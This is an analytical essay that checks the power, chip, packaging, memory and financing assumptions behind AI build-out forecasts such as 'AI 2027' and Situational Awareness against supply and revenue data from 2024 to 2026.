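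Forecasts for the US have risen quickly. In 2024, Epoch AI assumed that total US data-centre capacity would grow 15% a year, from about 40 GW to 90 GW in 2030. It set aside 60 GW for other uses, which left 30 GW for AI. The largest company might have a third of that and use 80% of its share for one training run, or about 8 GW, with a range of 2 to 45 GW. Epoch AI also estimated that a training run on the existing trend would need about 6 GW. It multiplied the 27 MW that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B by 5,000 for the extra compute, then divided by 24 for better chips, simpler arithmetic and longer runs.

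EPRI's white paper replaced that study a year later and put US AI data centres at more than 50 GW in 2030. In July 2026 Ostrovsky, also writing for Epoch AI, estimated 100 GW if the trend continued, and 10 GW for the largest training runs. The 2024 figure of 30 GW was a cautious estimate of supply and the 2026 figure extends a trend in demand, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, anyone who dismisses a scenario today because of the 30 GW figure is relying on an estimate that its own publisher has since replaced.

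### Gas

Most writers who think the US can find the power expect it to come from natural gas. Aschenbrenner makes the most detailed case in Situational Awareness. The Marcellus and Utica shale, gas fields around Pennsylvania, produce about 36 billion cubic feet a day, enough to run just under 150 GW of ordinary generators, or 250 GW of combined-cycle plants, which also use the heat from their exhaust. Supplying a 100 GW cluster with new gas would take about 1,200 wells. Forty rigs, each drilling three wells a month, could finish them in ten months. The Marcellus had about 80 rigs in 2019, twice as many as when he wrote.

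The fuel argument seems sound, but building the power plants is harder. Aschenbrenner estimates that 100 GW of gas plants would cost about $100 billion. *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* (Bye) cites an Epoch AI estimate of $3.5 billion for a plant that can run a 1 GW data centre, or $350 billion for 100 GW. Companies that could pay for a trillion-dollar cluster might be able to afford either. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) points out that the five technology companies whose capital spending the IEA tracks already invest more than the whole world invests in oil and gas production.

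Having the money to buy turbines doesn't guarantee that they can be delivered, however. If gas supplied the whole increase, expanding one cluster from 10 GW in 2028 to 100 GW in 2030 would require 45 GW of new turbines a year. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, AI as a whole also goes from 20% to 100% of US electricity production over the same two years, which would require nearly 200 GW a year. Neither figure includes spare turbines to cover maintenance or turbines for other customers. Aschenbrenner calls the turbines the harder part but thinks they are doable, based on their price and a two-year construction time. A turbine that has to run in 2030 must be ordered by 2028 at the latest, and earlier if the factory already has a queue. He doesn't estimate how many turbines manufacturers can make, so the claim that the US could do it is unproven.

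Past building rates are discouraging. The West County Energy Center, a 3.6 GW gas plant in Florida, took five years from permit to completion, and Bye found only one other US gas plant of similar size from the past 25 years. Aschenbrenner's 2030 cluster would need 28 plants the size of West County. The largest US power plant of any kind has a capacity of about 7 GW, so no existing US plant could power even the 10 GW cluster on its own.

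Smaller turbines on the data centre's own land are quicker. xAI brought a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days this way, and Cleanview reports that Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana will have ten gas plants. On-site power avoids the wait for a grid connection and for new transmission lines, which Bye says typically take about ten years. However, nitrogen dioxide levels in nearby parts of Memphis rose sharply after xAI installed its turbines. Reaching 10 GW would also take 71 installations of xAI's size. A rich company working on many sites at once could do this, but it would need a very large number of turbines and would compete for them with power companies.

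A data centre needs transformers whether it draws power from the grid or from a plant on site, because the voltage has to change between the generator, the lines and the servers. A scenario that counts only power plants therefore leaves out equipment that must arrive before the data centre can open.

### Nuclear, solar and batteries

New nuclear plants will come too late for any of the scenario dates before 2030. Vogtle 4 in Georgia, the most recent US reactor, took from 2013 to 2024 to build. Reopening a closed plant is faster, and Microsoft is reportedly paying $1.6 billion to restart 835 MW at Three Mile Island. But Bye estimates that perhaps as few as three other sites are suitable. If all four restarts were that size, they would supply about 3.3 GW, a third of what the leading company in "AI 2027" uses. Small modular reactors, which manufacturers hope to build more quickly, might start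 arriving around 2030.

Buying the output of a working reactor is faster still, but it takes electricity from existing customers. Amazon tried this with 960 MW from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Two utilities objected that the deal would let Amazon avoid its share of grid costs, and regulators blocked it.

Developers can build solar farms fairly quickly, but data centres also need power at night. At the December 2024 battery price Bye gives, $115 per kilowatt-hour, ten hours of storage for a 5 GW site (50 gigawatt-hours) would cost $5.75 billion. That is about 4% of the $150 billion Bye estimates for the site with its chips, so the price of batteries is not a strong objection to solar power. But ten hours of storage would not last through a cloudy week, and Bye concludes that the site would still need enough other power to run with no sun or wind. Bye also expects the battery supply chain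 to limit projects of this size.

### Flexible demand

Existing power plants may be the quickest source of power. Utilities have to build for the few hours when demand is highest, which is why US capacity is more than twice average output. Ostrovsky reports that the grid would have room for another 76 GW of demand if data centres partly shut down during those hours, cutting their yearly electricity use by 0.25%. That is equivalent to 22 hours of complete shutdown a year. The lost computing would be worth very little compared with what would be lost by waiting years for a power plant.

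On paper, this 76 GW exceeds the 50 GW that "AI 2027" needs in the US. This approach also makes batteries more useful, since a few hours of storage is too little to replace a power plant but could carry a data centre through a hot afternoon. But the 76 GW is a national total, and a company can only use the part that reaches its site. The idle plants would also burn more fuel, and the oldest are probably expensive to run. Ostrovsky adds that data centres would already be cutting their grid use at peak times if it were easy, but training needs steady power. Even a fraction of the 76 GW would matter, though, and it needs no new turbines.

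### Which demands can be met

The 1 GW cluster already exists. The 62 GW for all AI at the end of 2027 also looks likely. The chips sold by 2025 need 30 GW, so the total only has to double in two years, and Ostrovsky says that data centres' power needs have been doubling roughly every year. If the higher wattage is right and the chips in the story need 93 GW, the total has to grow by about 76% a year, which is still slower than doubling.

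The leading company's 10 GW is less certain. OpenAI had about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, so its capacity would have to grow 2.3-fold in each of the next two years. Quartz (2026) reported that Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme with Oracle and SoftBank, had planned about 7 GW of a targeted 10 GW. In August 2026 OpenAI also leased a 10 GW campus (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). These plans are large enough, but signing a lease doesn't mean the power is available, and Epoch AI expects Stargate's New Mexico site to be complete only in 2028. The company in the story will probably reach 10 GW late, and later still if it needs 15 GW.

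Aschenbrenner's 10 GW cluster for 2028 is further from current plans because he puts it all in one place or network. The largest site that Epoch AI expects by then is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, with 2,263 MW of computing hardware, or about 2.7 GW with cooling. The five largest planned sites come to 9.1 GW of hardware and at least 11 GW with cooling, so the cluster would need nearly all of their power, and they serve five different companies or partnerships. Someone could still build a bigger site in time, because Epoch AI lists only projects where construction has started, and its *AI data centers* says the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, but at that pace it would reach only about 6 GW of hardware by the end of 2028.

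A 4 GW training run in 2030, the bottom of EPRI's range, needs two sites the size of Fairwater with a fast connection between them. Google has reportedly built training clusters that span 15 to 50 miles, so this is feasible. One company would need six such sites for a 16 GW run, the top of the range. That might be possible if the US has 100 GW of AI data centres by then, but not if it has the 30 GW that Epoch AI forecast in 2024.

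A 100 GW cluster in 2030 would use as much power as Ostrovsky's trend projects for the entire US AI industry that year. Building it would need a mobilisation on the scale of a war effort, with turbine makers giving it priority over other customers, and Aschenbrenner suggests that it may take a national consortium. But if the 100 million H100e he forecasts need only 35 GW by then, they would use about a third of the industry total, which is also the share that Epoch AI's 2024 study gave to the largest company. His computing forecast for 2030 could therefore come true even if his power forecast is three times too high.

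## How many chips, packages and memory stacks do the scenarios need?

Aschenbrenner's 2030 cluster needs 100 million H100e even if it needs only a third of the power he expects. An AI chip is several pieces of silicon in one package. TSMC prints the processors on wafers, which are silicon discs 300 millimetres across, and cuts the wafers into rectangular dies. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking memory chips. TSMC then mounts the dies and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of wiring, a process it calls CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). The wiring layer is also made from a wafer, so the industry counts packaging capacity in wafers too. Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200, has two processor dies and eight memory stacks per package, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

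A Blackwell needs all eight of its memory stacks, so the step with the least capacity limits output. Suppose TSMC can print dies for 10 million chips and package 8 million, while the memory makers have stacks for 6 million. The industry can then make only 6 million chips, and a new factory for processor dies would not raise that number. A failed package also wastes the dies and memory inside it.

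Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes a chip's processor wafers about ten weeks before the chip's sale and starts packaging about eight weeks before. Chips sold in December 2027 therefore depend mostly on capacity in October.

### The "AI 2027" production forecast

In Dean's calculation, the performance of AI chips per unit of silicon area rises 1.35x a year and the total area of AI chips produced rises about 1.65x, so their total performance rises about 2.2x a year.

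He takes the 1.35x a year from a historical trend and checks it against Nvidia's plans. He expects the 2027 Rubin chip to match the performance of six H100s with 2.4 times the silicon, which is 2.5 times the performance per area after three years. This agrees with three years at 1.35x, which gives 2.46x. For the step from Blackwell to Rubin, his factors of 1.2x from more silicon, 1.7x from a newer TSMC process and 1.1x from other improvements multiply to 2.24x, short of the 2.4x he needs.

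The 1.65x comes from packaging and memory. Makers of both had reportedly expanded 2.5x in 2024, but TSMC planned only 1.6x a year through 2026 and SK Hynix projected 1.6x growth in demand. Dean expects both to double each year instead. He then divides by 1.2 because newer packages and taller memory stacks are harder to make, which gives about 1.65x. He doesn't derive the 1.2, and it brings his estimate close to the companies' 1.6x figures.

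He thought processor wafers were very unlikely to limit AI chips for three years. In 2023 AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's output on its two most advanced processes, 5nm and 3nm, and some of those lines were running at 70% of capacity. He calculated that if AI production doubled every year, it would still need no more than about 40% of existing capacity by 2027. Four doublings of 3% give 48%, but TSMC was also adding about 15% a year, which brings the share of the expanded capacity below 30%. After 2027 he expected wafers to slow the growth in chip area to about 1.25x.

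| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip area (million H100-sized chips) | 3 | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Performance per area (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Area × performance (million H100e) | 2.0 | 5.0 | 11.0 | 26.2 | 60 |
| Production in Dean's table (million H100e) | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |

The factor of 2.4 for 2027 is above the trend of 2.2 because Dean expects AI companies to design their own chips for running models by then, partly with AI help. At 2.2, production in 2027 would be about 55 million H100e, so only about 5 million of the 60 million depend on the story's AI progress.

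### Turning 60 million H100e into wafers and stacks

If every AI chip made in 2027 were a Rubin with Dean's specifications, 60 million H100e would take 10 million packages, at 6 H100e per package.

An H100 die measures 814 square millimetres, and about 60 fit on a wafer. Epoch AI puts the share of working dies at 50–85% for advanced processes. If 70% work and 95% of those survive packaging, one wafer provides about 40 good dies. At that rate, the 25 million H100-sized chips in Dean's table need about 625,000 processor wafers.

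A forecast by the Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES, reported in 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*, lets us estimate the number of packages per packaging wafer. DIGITIMES expects the industry to ship 26 million high-end AI chips in 2027, TSMC to package 85.8% of them, and TSMC's customers to need 2.165 million CoWoS wafers. That is about ten chips per wafer. This is a rough estimate because some of those wafers go to server processors and a Rubin is probably larger than the average AI chip.

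For memory, the central case gives each Rubin eight stacks, the same as a Blackwell. Dean also lists a larger Rubin with twelve.

| Needed for 60 million H100e in 2027 | Assumptions | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | 60 dies per wafer, 70% working (50–85%), 95% surviving packaging | 625,000 a year | 515,000–880,000 |
| Packaging wafers | 10 packages per wafer (7–15) | 83,000 a month | 56,000–119,000 |
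| Memory stacks | 8 per package (up to 12), 5% lost in packaging | 84 million a year | 84–126 million |

These figures imply 0.63 processor wafers for each packaging wafer. Longport's *Morgan Stanley*, a summary of the bank's research on Asian chip suppliers, reports 652,000 processor wafers and 953,000 packaging wafers for a group of AI projects, a ratio of 0.68. The two ratios were calculated from different data, so it is somewhat reassuring about the assumptions that they are close.

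Memory looks the hardest to supply. At 36 gigabytes per stack, as in Nvidia's B300, 84 million stacks hold 3 billion gigabytes. Memory makers sold about $35 billion of HBM in 2025, or 2.3 to 2.9 billion gigabytes at $12–15 per gigabyte, the price Epoch AI uses for an older generation. "AI 2027" would therefore need slightly more than all of 2025's output for its Rubins. The larger version of Rubin, with twelve stacks of 64 gigabytes, would require about three times as much memory.

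### Are 688,000 wafers processor wafers or packaging wafers?

An audit can go wrong by confusing the two kinds of wafer. A mid-2025 check of Situational Awareness converted a forecast of 688,000 wafers for AI processors in 2025 into about 12 million accelerators, or 17 per wafer. It also put AI's share of TSMC's leading-edge output at 6–7%.

The 688,000 figure comes from Morgan Stanley. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to consume 77% of wafers used for AI processors in 2025* reported it without saying whether the bank meant processor wafers or packaging wafers, though the article explains the high number by the size of the processor dies. The average of 17 chips per wafer could fit either kind. With the yields above, a processor wafer provides enough dies for 40 H100s or 20 Blackwells, and a packaging wafer might hold 10 to 15 large packages or more small ones.

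Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 380,000 advanced processor wafers in 2025, and about 560,000 of the roughly 640,000 packaging wafers supplied. Morgan Stanley's total is close to the packaging supply and nearly twice the number of processor wafers. The bank's figure for Google is 85,000 wafers, and Epoch AI estimates that Google used 81,000 packaging wafers. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) also reports that Morgan Stanley used CoWoS allocations to estimate Amazon's production that year.

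Morgan Stanley's wafers are probably packaging wafers, but some of the evidence doesn't fit, and only the bank could confirm it. The bank attributed 535,000 wafers to Nvidia, far more than Epoch AI's figure of 377,000 for packaging. It also valued all 688,000 wafers at $14.57 billion, or about $21,000 each, which is more than Epoch AI's price for either a packaging wafer ($12,000–17,000) or a 5nm processor wafer ($17,500).

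If so, the matching number of processor wafers is about 470,000, using the bank's ratio of 0.68. The author's total for TSMC was also wrong. The author assumed that 70–80% of TSMC's 14–15 million wafers used 7nm or newer processes, but that figure is almost certainly a share of revenue, which is how TSMC reports its mix. Advanced wafers cost much more than old ones, so they make up a smaller share of wafers than of revenue. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC made only about 3.4 million 3nm and 5nm wafers in 2025.

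AI's share of those was therefore about 14%, or 10–12% using Epoch AI's direct estimates for the four companies. The author calculated that Aschenbrenner's trend implied a share in the mid-teens for 2025 and said this target had been met. The author's own figure of 6–7% was only about half the target, though the corrected figures nearly reach it. The estimate of 12 million accelerators holds up better, since 17 per packaging wafer is plausible for a year when companies were still making many chips smaller than Blackwell.

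### Packaging and memory supply

All of these figures come from analysts and suppliers, because TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity. Epoch AI uses 13,000–16,000 wafers a month for the end of 2023, 35,000–40,000 for the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 for the end of 2025. Zhitong Finance's *The AI supply chain is being dismantled again* (2025) reports a July 2025 Morgan Stanley forecast of 93,000 for 2026. Newer estimates for 2026 are higher. Tom's Hardware gives over 106,000, and Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* (2026) quotes a Taiwanese newspaper's figure of more than 130,000. For 2027 they give 227,000 and 200,000 respectively. TSMC has therefore expanded capacity by 1.7–1.9x a year since the end of 2024, a little slower than the doubling Dean assumed but faster than the 1.6x TSMC had planned.

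Customers still want more packaging capacity. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called capacity "extremely tight" in July 2026. TSMC is considering raising its packaging prices by up to 20%. Packaging was only $8.3 billion of the $52 billion that Epoch AI estimates for AI chip components in 2025, so a 20% rise would have added about 3% to the total. A price rise of that size won't put off many buyers, but it suggests that the shortage is real.

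Equipment is another limit. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, put lead times for packaging tools at seven to nine months or more, so TSMC has to order the tools for its late-2027 capacity by early 2027. A Blackwell reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, and a Rubin could take seven times as long. Dean's forecast has no separate allowance for testing.

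However, other companies can do some of the packaging. DIGITIMES expects the packaging firms ASE and Amkor to need capacity for 466,000 wafers of CoWoS-like work in 2027, 5.5 times as much as in 2026. Amazon plans to use an Intel alternative for some of its chips from early 2027. Together with the 180,000 wafers a month of demand expected at TSMC, this would give the industry over twice the packaging that "AI 2027" needs.

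Memory has become scarcer. Epoch AI estimates that the four big chip designers used 99% of CoWoS capacity at the start of 2025 and 84% at the end, while their share of HBM rose from 64–68% in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. The HBM share rose partly because Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, up from 80 in the H100. Morgan Stanley's analysts also name HBM as a constraint, along with substrates, the boards on which finished packages sit. Dean's forecast doesn't include substrates.

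The HBM market roughly doubled in 2025, from $18 billion to $35 billion, while the four designers' spending on it rose 2.6-fold, from $12.1 billion to $31.5 billion, which raised their share from about 67% to 90%. Chinese buyers had stockpiled HBM before US export controls took effect in December 2024, and the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung sent them about 7 million stacks that month. After the controls, much of the supply that had gone to China went to American chip designers. The four designers already buy nearly all HBM, so from 2026 their supply can grow only as fast as the market.

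SK Hynix's chief executive expects the memory shortage to last through 2030. He has an interest in saying so, since customers who fear a shortage sign longer contracts, but the purchase data support his forecast. Higher memory prices would cost chip makers far more than TSMC's packaging price increase. HBM made up 60% of AI chip component costs in 2025, so doubling its price would have raised those costs by 60%.

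### Processor wafers became scarce early

Dean was too optimistic about wafers. In *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, Chen (2026) reported in September that TSMC was short of 3nm and 2nm capacity as well as packaging, with Nvidia and Apple taking most of the capacity.

Rubin uses 3nm, and the 625,000 wafers that "AI 2027" needs in 2027 are nearly half of the roughly 1.3 million 3nm wafers that TSMC made in 2025. They are only about 16% of the 3.8 million 3nm and 5nm wafers that Epoch AI estimates the whole world made that year. Apple probably used more 3nm wafers in 2025 than all four AI chip designers combined.

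Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) lists two new TSMC 3nm plants in Tainan, one due to start mass production in the first half of 2027 and the other a year later. It also reports that TSMC will more than double its 2nm capacity in 2027. That expansion could free 3nm lines if phone makers move to 2nm. Of the new plants, only the first can add to the supply of chips sold in 2027, since the second starts too late and a plant started now would take years to build.

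A wafer shortage doesn't have to reduce AI chip production, because AI companies can outbid other customers. Processor wafers cost the four designers $7 billion in 2025, 13% of their component bill. TSMC reportedly plans to charge 5–10% more for advanced wafers in 2027, which AI companies can afford more easily than phone makers can. So memory is probably still the tighter limit on AI chips, even though wafers ran short more than a year earlier than Dean expected.

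### Is the 2026 stock on track?

Dean expects the world to have 40 million H100e at the end of 2026. Epoch AI had counted more than 15 million H100e sold when it published its sales data in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. In May, Epoch AI put the total at around 20 million. It estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, so the industry added about 13 million H100e that year, 2 million more than Dean forecast.

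Extending the historical trend gives a much higher figure than his for 2026. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that capacity has grown 3.3x a year since 2022. At that rate, 20 million would become 66 million in a year. This is probably too high, because the one-off gain in memory supply is over and packaging is growing more slowly than it did in 2024.

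Estimating production from packaging capacity is safer. TSMC's average packaging capacity in 2026 is about 1.7–1.9 times its 2025 average, and if chips also gain 1.35x in performance per area, production rises to 30–34 million H100e. Total sales then reach 50–54 million. Dean's table implies that owners have retired 5 million, which leaves a stock of 45–49 million, above his 40 million. The stock would miss his figure if production grew by less than 1.9x in 2026, which could still happen if memory supply limited production.

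If 60–80% of the chips sold are in use, as they were at the end of 2025, the world will have 30–43 million H100e in operation at the end of 2026. Dean's figure is therefore being reached if it counts all existing chips, but may be slightly early if it counts only those in use.

His 60 million H100e for 2027 also looks achievable. If the industry ships the 26 million AI chips that DIGITIMES forecasts, they need to average 2.3 H100e each, slightly less than the 2.5 that Dean gives for a B200.

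### Scenarios for the 2030s

Aschenbrenner's 2030 cluster is a modest order for the chip makers. If performance per area keeps improving at 1.35x a year, the cluster needs about 420,000 processor wafers, an eighth of TSMC's 3nm and 5nm output in 2025. In 2024, Epoch AI also estimated that companies could have 100 million H100e for training by 2030, with a range of 20 to 400 million.

His forecast for all AI is much harder to meet. It implies four times TSMC's 2024 leading-edge output, or about 9 million wafers a year if leading-edge means 3nm and 5nm. Other customers would need about 3 million more, so TSMC would have to grow output 28% a year, from 3.4 million wafers in 2025 to 12 million in 2030. Its output rose by about 50% in 2025, but some of that probably came from filling idle lines. If output grew at the 15% a year that Dean gives for new capacity, TSMC would make only about 7 million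 wafers in 2030. Other manufacturers could supply some of the rest, but they had only about a tenth of advanced capacity in 2025.

"AI 2040" needs far more. If performance per area grows 1.35x a year, a chip made in 2034 would have nearly 20 times the H100's, and 60 billion H100e would take about 76 million processor wafers, or 20 years of world output at the 2025 rate. If output grew 15% a year, factories would make about 74 million wafers from 2026 to 2034. Using all of them for AI would still not be enough, and the wafers from the early years would carry much weaker chips. The scenario therefore needs chip factories to expand much faster than they do now, or chips to improve much faster than the trend.

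## Can revenue and finance pay for the build-out?

Chip makers will expand only if customers can pay them. Dean projects that the world will spend $1 trillion on AI data centres in 2027, or $1.2–1.4 trillion at current building costs. Aschenbrenner expects total AI investment to double roughly every year, reaching $1 trillion in 2027, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. He expects that a single training cluster would cost over $1 trillion by then.

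Most of this money buys chips that go out of date within a few years, so the owners have to earn it back quickly. Calculating the revenue needed per gigawatt makes the scenarios' totals easier to judge.

### Breaking even on one gigawatt

*Thoughts on the AI buildout* (Patel and Dean, 2025) estimates that the chips for one gigawatt cost about $30 billion and make up 60–70% of a data centre's cost. The building, cooling and power supply add $15 billion, bringing the total to $45 billion. The paper assumes the chips depreciate over three years and the building over 12 to 20.

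The other inputs in the table are assumptions. Electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the site runs at 80% of its peak. Investors and lenders require a return of 10% a year, calculated on half the purchase price because the owner pays the money back gradually. In the last row, the AI company's other costs, taxes and profit take a quarter of its revenue.

| One gigawatt, $ billion per year | Chips last 3 years | Chips last 6 years |
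|---|---|---|
| Chips ($30 billion) | 10 | 5 |
| Building, cooling and power supply ($15 billion over 15 years) | 1 | 1 |
| Electricity | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Staff and repairs | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Interest and return to investors | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Total cost | 14.3 | 9.3 |
| Revenue needed | 19 | 12 |

Doubling the chips' life cuts the revenue needed by about a third, while free electricity would cut it by only 4–7%. Published yearly costs are mostly at the low end of the range. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute* gives $9–11 billion, which matches a chip life of about four and a half to six years here, and Epoch AI's $8.5 billion matches about seven. Assuming a three-year chip life would add $3–6 billion to those figures.

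A three-year useful life for chips is probably too short while computing is scarce, because customers will rent an old chip if they can't get a new one. It becomes more realistic if supply catches up or power runs short. Companies are also buying more of the assets that wear out fastest. Microsoft's finance chief said that about 75% of its capital spending now goes on short-lived equipment such as processors, up from 50% a year earlier, according to 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026).

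The table also shows why AI companies pay so much for speed. A site's chips, if they last three years, lose about $0.8 billion of value each month they sit idle. Patel and Dean put power generation at 7% of a site's cost, or about $3 billion, so paying double for turbines is worthwhile if it opens the site four months earlier.

Each dollar spent on data centres therefore has to bring in 27 to 42 cents a year for as long as the chips last. In "AI 2027", the leading company uses 10 GW at the end of 2027, which requires $125–190 billion of revenue a year. Dean forecasts revenue of $140 billion for 2027, so the company can cover its costs. The industry spending he forecasts for 2025 to 2027 requires about $840 billion of revenue a year if chips last three years. If they last six, everything bought since 2023 is still running and requires about $650 billion a year.

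Aschenbrenner's $1 trillion cluster would need $270–420 billion a year, and his total investment would need $4.3–5.9 trillion a year by 2030. He argues that office workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year worldwide, so an AI that could replace even a fraction of them would be worth the investment. In his nearer-term example, a third of Microsoft Office's 350 million subscribers pay $100 a month for an AI add-on. That would bring in $140 billion a year, a third to a half of what the trillion-dollar cluster would need.

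OpenAI has almost that many customers, but they pay much less. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports about 100 million paying ChatGPT customers. Even if all of OpenAI's revenue came from them, they would pay an average of $33 a month.

### Revenue so far

Dean assumed OpenAI would be the leading company, and critics in 2025 found his $140 billion figure for 2027 implausible. The table compares his figures for 2025 and 2026 with the latest ones for Anthropic and OpenAI.

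| $ billion | 2025 revenue | 2026 revenue | Latest run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company in "AI 2027" | 14 | 45 | 50 (forecast for end of 2026) |
| Anthropic | 4.6 (company filing) | 33.2 by September (company figure) | 81 on 31 October (company filing) |
| OpenAI | about 15 (estimate) | 10 in July–September (unnamed source) | about 50 at end of November (press report) |

Anthropic's figures come from its initial public offering (IPO) documents. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) gives the 2025 revenue, and Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) gives the total to September. The run rate is from Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Even if revenue stayed at its October level for the rest of the year, Anthropic would take in about $53 billion in 2026, more than Dean forecast.

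The evidence on OpenAI is weaker. Patel and Dean expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn $20 billion together in 2025, which leaves about $15 billion for OpenAI. The $10 billion figure for the third quarter comes from one anonymous Bloomberg source, cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and OpenAI declined to comment. At the end of September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. But *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investors that month that its run rate was about $50 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives the same run rate two months later, with revenue for the quarter running nearly 20% below the company's projections.

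OpenAI has reached the run rate that Dean gave for the end of 2026, though its revenue for the year will probably be about $10 billion short of his figure. Aschenbrenner extrapolated OpenAI's trend of doubling every six months to a run rate of $100 billion in mid-2026, about twice what the company had in September.

Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. So Anthropic's lead is smaller than it looks, but neither company has published enough to say by how much.

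Dean's figure of $140 billion in revenue for 2027 is within Anthropic's reach. A steadily growing company's revenue for a year is roughly its annual run rate in the middle of that year, so Anthropic needs a run rate of about $140 billion by the end of June 2027. To get there, it would have to add about $7.4 billion a month to its run rate, and it added $10 billion in October. Its quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%, but October's 14% rise is about the same pace as 47% a quarter. The main risk is probably that five customers provide about a quarter of its revenue.

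### Profits and computing bills

Dean forecasts that the leading company's revenue will overtake its computing bill in 2026, at $45 billion against $40 billion. Anthropic has already passed that point, with revenue of $16.3 billion and computing costs of nearly $9 billion in the first half of 2026. Its net loss for the half-year was $80.7 billion, but Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports that $72.4 billion of this was a non-cash change in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. The operating loss, which excludes that change, was $0.7 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent.

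Anthropic probably spent $10–11 billion on computing in the third quarter, or about 60% of its revenue. Khaleej Times reports "an additional $5 billion in computing costs", which is probably the increase on the second quarter. If it were the quarter's total, revenue per dollar of computing would have risen from $1.80 to $3.40, but the newspaper reports that it fell. A $5 billion increase also fits the rise of about $7 billion in total operating costs. If computing costs 60% of revenue, a gigawatt must earn $15–24 billion a year instead of $12–19 billion.

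OpenAI is much further from covering its costs with revenue. Its operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, and it spent about two dollars for every dollar it earned. It is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has completed the first $11 billion, which would cover one more quarter like the last. The money may last somewhat longer because an operating loss includes some non-cash costs, such as shares given to staff.

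### Who pays for the data centres

Cloud companies buy most of the hardware and rent it to the AI companies. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion. The four companies spent over $210 billion of that between July and September, 84% more than a year earlier. Some of this spending isn't for AI, but the total leaves out Oracle, SpaceX and all of China. Dean's figure of $600 billion for 2026 was about right, and Aschenbrenner's $500 billion was probably too low.

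Until recently these companies could pay for everything out of their profits. The table compares the cash their businesses generated in the third quarter with what they spent on buildings and equipment. The difference is free cash flow. Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ* supplies most of the spending and free cash flow figures, and most of the first column is calculated from them.

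| July–September 2026, $ billion | Cash from operations | Capital spending | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 42 | 76 | −34 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 42 | 51 | −9 |
| Meta | 33 | 35 | −2 |
| Microsoft | 58 | 39 | 19 |
| Total | 175 | 201 | −26 |

Together they spent about 15% more than they took in. A year earlier, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had a combined $36 billion left over. Part of the change is temporary, because Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion EU fine and built up stocks of its AI chips to sell. But Microsoft's result looks better than it otherwise would because some suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late. Its spending total of $45 billion for the quarter also includes leases and equipment not yet paid for, and is $6 billion more than the cash it spent.

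The gap will widen in 2027. Alphabet alone expects to spend more than $300 billion, and SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion, over three times what it raised in its record IPO in June. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) quotes a Bank of America estimate that the largest cloud companies will spend up to $1,163 billion, with free cash flow of about minus $163 billion. The estimate implies that these companies will generate about $1 trillion in cash, enough to pay for roughly 86% of the spending. 王's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026) gives an industry expectation of $1.3 trillion. Either figure makes Dean's $1 trillion for 2027 look realistic.

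These companies can borrow $163 billion in a year. LaC News24 reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and that Goldman Sachs expects another $400 billion of borrowing in 2027. They are also selling shares. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion and Meta up to $95 billion.

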